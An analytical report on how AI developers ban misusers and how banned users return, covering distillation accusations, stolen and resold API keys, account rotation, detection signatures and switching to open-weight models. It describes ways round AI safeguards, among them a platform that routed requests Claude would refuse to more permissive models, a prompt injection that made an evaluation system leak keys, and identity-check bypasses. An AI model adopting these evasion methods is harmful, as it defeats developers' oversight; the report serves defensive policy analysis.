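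The experience of Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, provides some evidence that safeguards on the model itself can work. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the company tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, whose cyber safeguards are stricter than those of Anthropic's older models. The safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model as the main teacher and Opus mostly to grade its answers.

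Identity checks make a model's answers more expensive to collect. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. Anyone replacing 5,000 banned accounts might then need thousands of identities that can pass the checks. But the checks are less useful against a stolen API key, since its owner may be a real company that has passed them. They also do nothing about transcripts that a reseller has already saved.

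### Disputes over the accusations

The accused companies have said little in public. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot declined to comment on the September findings, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours. Alibaba had not answered a question from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the accusations in June. Their silence doesn't establish much, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons not to discuss its training data.

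China's Ministry of Commerce has answered more directly. It first rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). On 9 September it called the accusations groundless, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the more specific accusation that companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions.

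*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) (roughly, "The founders of China's large models are politically foolish"), a commentary republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic groups three separate matters under the term "distillation attack": breach of contract, fraud with fake accounts, and the forwarding of customers' data. The author thinks the purpose is to persuade American lawmakers to ban training on another model's answers altogether. He also criticises the Chinese founders for not foreseeing that a contract dispute could become a national security issue.

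Separating these complaints makes the bans easier to defend. Anthropic can close an account for using a false identity or getting around its regional restrictions without settling whether training on its answers should be illegal. The accusation that Qwen owes much of its ability to Claude needs far more evidence.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to make that accusation. NDTV Profit notes that distillation lets rivals offer better models for less money, which could undercut Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise companies that distil American models, close loopholes in the limits on chip exports to China and make it easier for American developers to share information. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, the Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military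 companies two days before the letter's date, and Alibaba is challenging that decision in court.

Anthropic is fighting lawsuits from music publishers, who say it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. One claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic argues that the copying was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. It is awkward for Anthropic to defend its own use of other people's work while objecting to how others use Claude's answers, though the parallel is not exact because the lawsuits don't involve fake accounts.

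The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, backed the accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. It named six companies, five of which are among Anthropic's seven. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the coordinated extraction and the misuse of accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory strengthens the claim that the campaigns happened, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American developers that made the accusations.

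People disagree more about how much the campaigns contributed to rival models. The debate has centred on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 16 July and that matches or beats the best American models on several benchmarks. A week later, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm distillation (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, however, OpenAI accused Moonshot of it (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

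Anthropic's September findings give more reason to think that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but the number of exchanges does not show how much K3 gained from them. The same is true of Qwen. Anthropic has argued since February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that export controls therefore work better than they appear to. The argument may be correct, but it also supports a policy Anthropic already favoured.

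A direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only whether the data includes Claude's answers, and compare the results. Alibaba could do this with Qwen, but it would have little reason to publish the result if the difference were large.

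## How banned users get back in

A banned user can get back to the same model by opening a new account, switching to a spare one, paying a reseller or using someone else's API key. The developers' reports contain examples of all four, and some users combine them.

To open a new account, a banned user usually needs an email address, an internet connection that isn't linked to the banned account, and sometimes a phone number or payment card. Software can automate much of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6201, a hacking group it links to China, try to use a public script that signs up for paid AI accounts and immediately cancels them.

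Some users plan to abandon each account. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, the Russian speakers behind a malware campaign called ScopeCreep used temporary email addresses for one-off ChatGPT sessions, in which they made small improvements. Closing such an account after the session doesn't affect the user, who wasn't going to log in again. To stop these users, OpenAI has to recognise that the next session comes from the same people.

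Spare accounts are quicker to use because they exist before the ban. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Alibaba had a second pool ready when Anthropic closed its first. Users can also combine their accounts. UNC5673, another group that Google Threat Intelligence Group links to China, used public tools that put Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single address. The user's program sends every request to that address, and the tool passes it to an account that still works. If a developer closes one account out of ten, the tool can keep using the other nine, and the user may not notice.

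### The research platform that came back within days

The clearest timeline of a return comes from the research platform described earlier, which Anthropic banned in May 2026. Its customers, scientists in unsupported countries, reached Claude through a service with zero data retention. Its developers wrote the software using separate accounts, which they got from resellers or registered under made-up identities.

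Anthropic therefore had to cut off both the developers and their customers. It banned every account it had associated with the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic. It also told the other AI companies affected, as well as government authorities. Few of the takedowns in Anthropic's report involved more than this, but it did not keep the platform out:

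- Within days, the operator had access to Claude again.
- Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions, registered to new identities.
- The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

Anthropic does not name these partners. They presumably serve many customers unconnected to the platform, who would have lost access if Anthropic had cut off a whole partner. Without stored prompts, it would have been hard to tell the platform's customers from everyone else.

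The platform's developers lost access for only a few days, and its customers may not have lost it at all, so the ban probably prevented very little use of Claude.

Investigators learned more after the operator returned. Anthropic already knew that the platform sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. It then saw the developers change the service so that sensitive requests went to more permissive models. The developers also wrote a pre-release test that submitted requests Claude normally rejects and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the work as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

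Anthropic also found evidence that the customers' research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The developers had apparently been careless with their own accounts again. In September, four months after the first bans, Anthropic was still banning accounts connected to the platform as it found them.

### Using someone else's key

A stolen API key lets a banned user back in without an account of his own. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, ran his month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. According to Anthropic, he built a tool that searched public software containers (packaged programs that developers publish for others to run) for API keys left inside by mistake. The tool checked which keys worked and spread his requests across them.

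Spreading the requests across several keys made them harder to notice, because a slight increase in calls on each of ten keys is easier to miss than a tenfold jump on one. Even after a developer finds one of the keys, the attacker can continue with the rest.

Over three weeks, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, used the key to attack a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue attacking a non-profit organisation they had already broken into. One affiliate also used it, in effect at the key owner's expense, to work on his online shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police.

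That affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one case he took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then targeted AI companies, including a vendor that builds on other companies' models. He slipped malicious instructions into the vendor's automated system for evaluating AI, which caused it to reveal its credentials, including API keys for several AI providers.

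His attacks then switched automatically from his own keys to the victim's, which he used against both the vendor and unrelated targets. From that point, closing his own account would not have stopped him. Anthropic says he went on to attack roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, using much the same method each time.

He tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. A stolen key presumably gives the thief access only to the models its owner can use, so keys for public models would not have been enough. This suggests that developers can exclude people more effectively from a model offered only to a few approved users than from one that anyone with a credit card can pay to use.

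### Why the key should go and the account should stay

Suppose a delivery company uses Claude to answer customers' questions, and a thief steals the company's API key and uses it to attack a political party. Anthropic sees the malicious requests coming from the company's account. If it bans the account, the company's customer service stops working and its staff lose access, while the thief switches to another stolen key.

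Revoking only the stolen key is the better remedy. It still shuts the thief out, but the company keeps its account and any other keys. Its staff can create a new key and put it in their software, so the interruption might last an hour instead of the weeks an appeal could take.

Investigators first have to realise that two people are using the key. The thief's activity appears to be the owner's, which Anthropic lists as one of the benefits of stealing a key, along with free computing and something to sell. If the thief scans political parties' websites, the owner may look like an attacker. Asking the owner about the requests could settle the question quickly, but it would warn the owner if they really were the attacker.

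Replacing a key helps only briefly unless the owner also fixes the leak. A programmer who left the old key in a public app may leave the new one there too, and an intruder who is still inside a company's systems can read the new key. Some ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials in their victims' accounts, including cloud API keys, to keep their access after the victims replaced the stolen ones. Victims therefore also need to look for keys that nobody on their staff created.

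A single break-in can also expose keys at many companies. In March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects a company's software to several AI providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this could have exposed a considerable number of AI keys. Developers can revoke the keys they know about, but each affected company has to work out whether it ran the compromised version.

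### The market for resold access

Thieves often sell stolen API keys instead of using them. Anthropic describes a trade in which they sell keys and session tokens (which keep a user logged in) to brokers, who supply resellers. A reseller passes its customers' requests through a stolen key until the key's usage runs out, then switches to another. Someone banned from Claude can buy access from a reseller without creating an Anthropic account. If Anthropic revokes the key, the customer might notice a short interruption at most.

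Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Someone with a valid account who wanted a discount could therefore end up supplying access to people Anthropic had banned.

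Changing a password may not stop this kind of theft. In a similar scheme, criminals set up websites that imitated services offering several AI models, and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of programs such as Claude Code. The malware stayed on the computer and sent the criminals each new login, including any made after the victim or the AI company reset the account. The victim had to remove the malware before a reset could lock the criminals out.

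Buying resold access also carries risks for banned users. A spy has to trust the reseller with everything he types, and a fraudster may pay for Claude and get a weaker model. Neither can easily complain. But the reports include enough operations that relied on resellers, including the dating app studio and the research platform, to suggest that many users accept these risks.

### An influence operation that returned

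In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of accounts that produced articles and posts in English, French and Russian. *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes activity that originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI began investigating after reading a threat report from Meta.

A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned a new set of accounts that were trying to produce material for the same operation. The content appeared on the same websites as before, which posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK, so the connection was fairly easy to see.

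Nimmo and colleagues found that the operators were making far fewer images than before, and cite VIGINUM, a French agency that noticed the same drop after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators now used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos, some of which praised Russia's role in Africa. An AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with another company's tool, read the scripts on YouTube and TikTok.

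The operation seems to have drawn little attention. In August 2025, its main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos more widely or that news media had cited them.

OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale only because later research showed that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fake. The operation had been less successful than OpenAI thought even before the first ban, so the ban does not explain the lower rating.

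OpenAI also doesn't say when the new accounts first appeared, so the year between its two reports doesn't measure how long the ban kept the operators away. The newsreader was already on TikTok in January 2025, about three months after the first report, so the operation was evidently still active then, whether or not it was using ChatGPT.

### What developers do to keep them out

Developers have several ways to recognise or discourage a returning user, but any of them can fail or catch people who have done nothing wrong.

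#### Behavioural signatures

A behavioural signature lets a developer recognise a user by how he works, even after he changes his name and email address. The Bangladeshi operator's program, for example, always asked for the same batch of headlines, stories and image prompts. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detection based on his habits. An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude the same file of instructions in hundreds of sessions. The file would also be easy to recognise on a new account.

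But users can change their habits. Nimmo and colleagues say that large scam centres very often respond to a ban by starting again and changing part of what they do. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which people online had started to treat as a sign of AI writing. Its operators seem to have been hiding from readers more than from OpenAI, but a similar change could defeat a signature based on style.

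A signature that is too broad will match innocent users. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through OpenAI's tip about someone who had returned to ChatGPT. He used the same template for his batches of 50 political tweets and for shop advertising. A signature based only on batches of 50 upbeat tweets would presumably flag many marketing agencies. Adding the political topics and hashtags would make it more precise, but the operator can easily change those.

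#### Organisation-wide bans

Closing an organisation account stops a banned person from continuing through a colleague's login. It does little against someone like GTG-30006, the Iranian malware developer who had 16 organisations with one user each.

Banning the company or agency behind the accounts is more useful than banning the accounts alone. After Anthropic traced a network of fake news sites to a French advertising agency, it banned the associated organisation as well as the account. Anthropic can then close any later account it links to the agency without proving new misuse. But this depends on identifying the right company or agency, and companies can hide behind others, as MiniMax did when it set up a reseller through a shell company.

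These bans also affect colleagues. Anthropic found two influence operations run by advertising or marketing firms that also did ordinary commercial work. A copywriter at such a firm might lose access while working on an honest campaign for a supermarket. This may be acceptable when management ordered the misuse, but it is much harder to justify when one employee acted alone.

Banning an individual can be nearly pointless when they work for a criminal organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes signs that some workers in the Poipet network were victims of trafficking, including records of their debts and conversations about escape. If OpenAI keeps one of them out, the bosses can give the work to someone else. OpenAI says it took steps to make regaining access harder for the network, but it doesn't describe them, presumably because that would help the scammers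 avoid them.

#### Payment and identity checks

A payment check links an account to a card or bank account, so a developer can notice when a banned user pays with the same one. It doesn't work on free accounts, which GTG-30006 used. Other users pay with stolen cards or easily replaced virtual cards.

Identity checks are harder to get around because the user needs an identity document as well as a way to pay. Anthropic uses them selectively, when an account shows signs of resale or use in an unsupported country. But a determined criminal may be able to pass them. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 ran an "account factory", in which bots created accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, with automated steps to get past identity verification.

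He also sent people to fake verification pages that passed everything the victims entered to the real service. They completed a genuine identity check, and he took over the verified session and kept copies of their documents. Anthropic does not report that he used either method against an AI company. Both would probably need some adjustment to work there, but AI companies that rely on similar checks have reason to worry.

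Stronger checks create problems for honest users even when they work. Users have to give another company a copy of their passport, which someone could later steal. People without suitable documents may lose access altogether. And if a criminal has already opened an account with someone's stolen documents, the victim could find that she is banned when she tries to sign up.

Requiring identity documents from everyone would burden millions of ordinary users, and criminals who can buy or steal a verified identity would still get in. That is a good argument for asking for documents only when there is reason for suspicion or when the user wants a capability that could do serious harm.

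#### Regional blocks

Regional blocks are the easiest of these measures to get around, since a VPN is often enough. Fortune (2026) reported that the users who promoted the International Burke Institute got past OpenAI's restriction on Russia this way. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), two Chinese clusters also used VPNs, and one of them wrote its requests in Simplified Chinese. The language was only a weak clue to the users' location, because many people who write in Simplified Chinese live where OpenAI is available.

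Developers could block known VPNs as well, but this would shut out people who use them for privacy or to escape censorship. It would also do little to stop skilled operators, who can rent servers in the United States or route their traffic through home internet connections. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that developers look for network traces of the software that pools accounts. This is more targeted, though companies also use some of this software legitimately to manage their keys for several models.

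Regional blocks mainly hurt the people who obey them. A student in Tehran who wants help with her chemistry homework can't use Claude without breaking the rules, while three propaganda offices in the same country had accounts. Developers may have legal or political reasons to keep the blocks, but the blocks do a poor job of keeping banned users out.

### What a temporary ban is worth

A ban that keeps someone out for only a few days can still be valuable if it comes at the right time. If the ShinyHunters affiliate who spent 34 hours copying login tokens had lost access at the start and needed three days to find another key, some of the companies might have noticed the break-in and locked him out. A three-day ban would have barely affected the Bangladeshi news channel, which had a month of videos queued.

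Bans also make misuse more expensive. Suppose a user needs *n* accounts at a time, each costs *c* dollars to replace, and each lasts *d* days before the developer closes it. The user then spends an average of *nc/d* dollars a day on replacements.

- Daily cost of staying online = *n* × *c* / *d*

A user with 30 accounts that cost $10 each and last 30 days pays $10 a day to replace them. If the developer finds the accounts after three days instead, the user pays $100 a day. These prices are invented, but they illustrate how faster detection raises the user's expenses by making him replace accounts more often, a benefit that the earlier calculation of prevented output left out.

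Whether this stops him depends on what he earns. In messages that OpenAI could not verify, the Poipet scammers mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars. Scammers making that much could easily afford $100 a day. Someone who writes political tweets for a small fee might not bother. The expense matters least to people who steal keys, since they pay little for access and someone else pays for the usage.

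A returning user also gives investigators another chance to identify him, because he rarely replaces everything at once. One reseller's relay shared proxies with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. The Stop News operators opened new ChatGPT accounts but kept their old websites. The research platform's developers found new identities but used them to write code that revealed how their service avoided Claude's refusals.

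This works only when the developer notices that the user has returned. A careful user who changes his address, tools and habits may look like a new customer, and the developer may count the ban as a success.

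## Switching to other models after a ban

A ban prevents only the work that the user can't do equally well some other way. He can move to another company's model, run an open-weight model on his own machines, use ordinary software such as a translation program, or do the job by hand. The share of the work he replaces in these ways is *q* in the earlier calculation of prevented output. If *q* is 1, the ban prevents nothing, even if the user never gets back into his old account.

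One view is that *q* is close to 1 for most users, so bans merely displace misuse. The opposing view is that a ban pushes users towards weaker models and makes them rebuild their tools. Each view fits some kinds of work much better than others.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the best-documented case of someone carrying on without a model's help. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with one of his plans while he still had his account, so the case shows the effect of a refusal, not a ban. Either way, the user has to do without the model for a particular job.

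In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. She later became prime minister. His draft had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her stance on immigration, including with complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
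- using fake accounts and local internet users to stir up anger over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger about US tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of October, he returned with a status report on the operation and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered the first five themes but left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

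OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. It first appeared in late October, when many of the accounts using it were created. The posts included memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about the effect of US tariffs on Japanese farmers. As far as OpenAI could tell, none of this came from its models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another company's image generator.

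Such a rare hashtag is good evidence that the operation went ahead, but much weaker evidence that the operators replaced ChatGPT with another language model. The user already had a fairly complete plan when he asked for help, and his colleagues could have finished it themselves.

The refusal may have weakened the launch. The first hashtag was slightly awkward Japanese, which a good language model might have caught beforehand. But the operators seem to have fixed the problem within weeks, since accounts posting the same memes switched to a more natural version in November.

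The campaign had very little reach. By late November, none of the YouTube videos that investigators found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so the low reach should not be credited to ChatGPT's refusal. His unit's other work did poorly too. In another update, he counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments.

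### Models on the user's own machines

The user called the wider programme "cyber special operations". According to his reports, 300 operators worked on it in his province alone, and there were similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write content and prepare internal documents. They mainly ran open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, on their own machines.

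According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and even if true, it doesn't show that the teams came to rely on these models. But the claim is plausible, because OpenAI had previously caught other users from China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

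No AI company can stop these teams from using copies of models they already have. Much of the programme didn't need a language model. The user described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operators posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. When OpenAI closed his account, he lost help with editing his status reports, which a local model could probably provide.

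It is a little strange that the user showed ChatGPT his reports on covert operations when his colleagues had DeepSeek and Qwen. He may have thought ChatGPT wrote better, or found it convenient. OpenAI learned about the campaign because he used ChatGPT for these reports. If it had banned him after his first request and he had moved to a local model, its investigators would probably never have seen the hashtag. A ban that pushes a user to another model can therefore leave the harm in place and make it harder to detect.

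GTG-17002, the Chinese defence researcher, also had his own model. According to Anthropic, he used Claude to build a suite of about 16 modules for suppressing air defences and for electronic warfare, which includes jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The software estimated what enemy radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them, then ranked the targets and assigned jamming flights to them over campaigns lasting several days.

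Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic linked him to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

He ran his own local model alongside Claude and let it use the suite's functions as tools. Anthropic doesn't name the model or describe what he used it for. Claude may have done the difficult programming while the local model operated the finished software, where no foreign company could see it.

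After the ban, he could ask the local model to write the next version. But that model was probably worse at programming than Claude, because otherwise he would have had little reason to show an American company 12 versions of a military planning tool. So the ban probably makes new features slower to build or less reliable, though it is hard to say by how much.

### A criminal service that wasn't independent

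Criminals sell AI services that supposedly can't be banned. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums, was advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for generating malware, ransomware and phishing content. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, combined with open-source software.

Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox. This may have affected customers who had never opened a Google account and thought no company could cut them off. But Xanthorox also used other companies' products, so it may have continued with those. Google doesn't report what happened to Xanthorox afterwards.

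Google takes the case as a sign that threat actors struggle to develop their own models and have to rely on mature ones. Training a capable model from scratch is surely a struggle, since it takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, but downloading an open-weight model is far easier. Xanthorox's makers still chose commercial models while advertising independence from them, which suggests that they found commercial models better or cheaper to run. But Google published its findings in February 2026, and open-weight models have improved since then.

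### How far behind the substitutes are

Someone banned by one company may not have to settle for a weaker model. In a campaign that Google first noticed in December 2025, criminals got chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a malicious command hidden among the steps. They then used the chatbots' public sharing links to lead people to these chats. They did this with ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, so a ban from one would have left them with the other four.

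The quality of open-weight models matters more when none of the leading developers will serve a user, or when he doesn't trust them with his plans. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how far these models trail the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Its general estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several measures of a model's ability into one score. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the average at four months for models released since January. Its *Open-weight models* page, which collects its work on the subject, lists two newer estimates for narrower skills.

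| Published | What Epoch compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This lag is an average, and the scores of individual models are quite uncertain. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days apart in April 2026, scored 151.6 and 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap (roughly 148 to 159 and 155 to 166). The lag in real work could also be longer than the measured lag if developers have tuned their models to do well on familiar kinds of question.

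A hacker who has to switch to the best open-weight model gives up roughly the latest six to seven months of progress in AI hacking abilities. On Epoch's cyber index, that model is GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, a company that Anthropic accuses of trying to copy American models' hacking abilities.

A banned user who switches to an open-weight model loses some capability but still has a lot. GTG-1002 used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025, 13 months before Epoch published its estimate of the lag. If the lag on Epoch's tests carries over to real attacks, open-weight models should by now be at least as good at hacking as the version of Claude that GTG-1002 used. A similar group could then run the same kind of operation on its own servers, without an account that could be closed.

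Epoch AI also reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker who did the same could strike before people could update. A thousand dollars would be a small expense for a spy agency or a successful ransomware gang.

The lag doesn't account for the time it takes to switch, which might be an afternoon, or the cost of hardware. The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, while a fraudster may have only a gaming PC. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models' performance within a year. The fraudster could therefore be further behind than a government agency with its own data centre. He could rent a larger open-weight model from a hosting company, but that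 company could ban him too.

### Work that moves easily

Translation and short social media posts are easy to move to another model. OpenAI found a clear example of such work in accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted six of them. Views ranged from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for one from an account with more than 600,000.

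OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, slightly clumsier tweets from another model would have done almost as well. A ban from ChatGPT stops the operation from using it to write tweets, but the operation can still post from the account with 600,000 followers.

Some scams are similar. A group that probably operated from Cambodia posed as law firms and promised to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes asking for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Older and smaller models or a bilingual employee can do this reasonably well.

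A banned attacker can also easily get small pieces of code from another model. HONESTCUE, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in September 2025, asks Gemini for a short program that downloads and runs another file. Google says the prompt would be unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know its purpose. Many other models could write the same program. The attacker would have to change the malware to call one of them, but that is a small job for someone who built it.

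Someone whose requests are plainly malicious might get more from a weaker model that answers all of them than from a stronger one that refuses most. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from GTG-30006, the Iranian malware developer. A skilled user can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

### Work that suffers

A long, autonomous break-in is harder to move to another model because small differences between models compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a strong model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time has a chance of about 5 per cent. Someone who needs a single step, such as translating one email, would barely notice the difference.

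These percentages are invented, and real agents can often notice a mistake and try again. An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by attacking more targets. With about eight times as many attempts, he would expect roughly the same number of successes. This might suit a criminal who will steal from any company with poor security, like the one who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days. But a spy who wants one ministry's mailbox can't substitute other targets, and every failed attempt gives the ministry another chance to notice him.

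Searching for unknown software flaws probably also depends on strong models. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, had agents make thousands of calls to a decompiler, which turns compiled software into more readable code. A weaker model might miss a flaw in that code or produce many false leads that the operators would have to check by hand.

Users also have to adapt their tools to the new model, though this is getting easier. GTG-10007 saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and another model could presumably read much of this. Attackers can also download frameworks such as PentAGI, which Anthropic says reproduce much of the structure that earlier groups had to build themselves. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked the AI companies, ran a similar platform that sent its requests to models through a gateway on his own system. With that setup, switching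 models might take little more than changing a setting.

Instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The operator behind GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, would probably have to rewrite some of his agents' instructions after switching, which could slow him down for a few days or weeks.

A biology case from May 2026 gives some evidence that restrictions can push people towards weaker models. A researcher outside the United States used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and that a stronger model would have contributed substantially more.

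This supports the case for restricting the best models, with some reservations. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the researcher moved to a weaker Claude model because of a classifier, rather than to another company's model because of a ban. Anthropic also couldn't see what he might have asked other companies' models. The platform in the chikungunya case could fall back on a competitor's model, so its customers may have lost much less.

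Banned users' efforts to regain access are further evidence that they don't see the alternatives as equally good. That platform's operator could have sent all of its traffic to other models after the ban, but he went back to Claude. This shows that he valued the difference between the models, though not how large it was. He may also have returned because his customers expected Claude or because his software already worked with it.

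Even when a ban denies someone an important ability, the effect is temporary if open-weight models keep improving at their current pace. If only the best closed model could write a certain exploit in October 2026, an open-weight model might be able to write it by April or May 2027. Software companies can use those months to find and fix the flaw, and their customers can install the update. If they don't, the banned attacker may be able to use an open-weight model to exploit the flaw.

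## What happens when developers pass on what they learned

A developer that bans a fraudster can't take down his fake investment site or warn the people he is writing to. A web host can remove the site, and a messaging service can close the accounts he writes from, but they may not know about him unless someone tells them.

Companies often see different parts of the same operation. Anthropic notes that a social media company usually spots an influence operation after its posts are circulating, while an AI developer may see someone planning it and writing the posts. The developer can't follow the posts once the user copies them elsewhere, but the social media company can see which accounts publish them, and a web host may know who pays for the fake news site they link to.

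A user who relies on a model at every stage gives its developer more to pass on. In June 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described ChatGPT accounts whose behaviour resembled North Korea's remote-job schemes. The core operators automated résumé writing and looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops, which someone elsewhere could then control remotely. Other users, probably contractors, got help with application questions and coding tests.

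OpenAI shared what it had learned about each stage of the schemes with other companies and the authorities. An employer could use this information to check its laptops for remote-control software, and police could look for the people hosting those laptops. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone did, and it said it couldn't judge how well the schemes had worked without information from others.

### What developers share and what they keep private

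Developers mostly share indicators, such as domains, IP addresses and account names. The recipient searches its own records for them, checks what else the matching accounts have done and decides what to do under its own rules.

Some indicators can reveal more of an operation than others. Anthropic published a sample of the domains of LKM Company's fake news sites, along with an identifier for their shared hosting setup. The host could use that identifier to find all of the sites, including those whose domains weren't published.

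Publishing indicators lets anyone check for them, including victims the developer doesn't know about. But the operator can read them too, which matters more if he learns something he didn't already know. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, had agents checking whether security products detected its malware, so it would probably learn little from a public list of its malware that it couldn't find out itself. But a propagandist who learns that investigators recognised him by the format of his prompts can change the format before he opens his next account.

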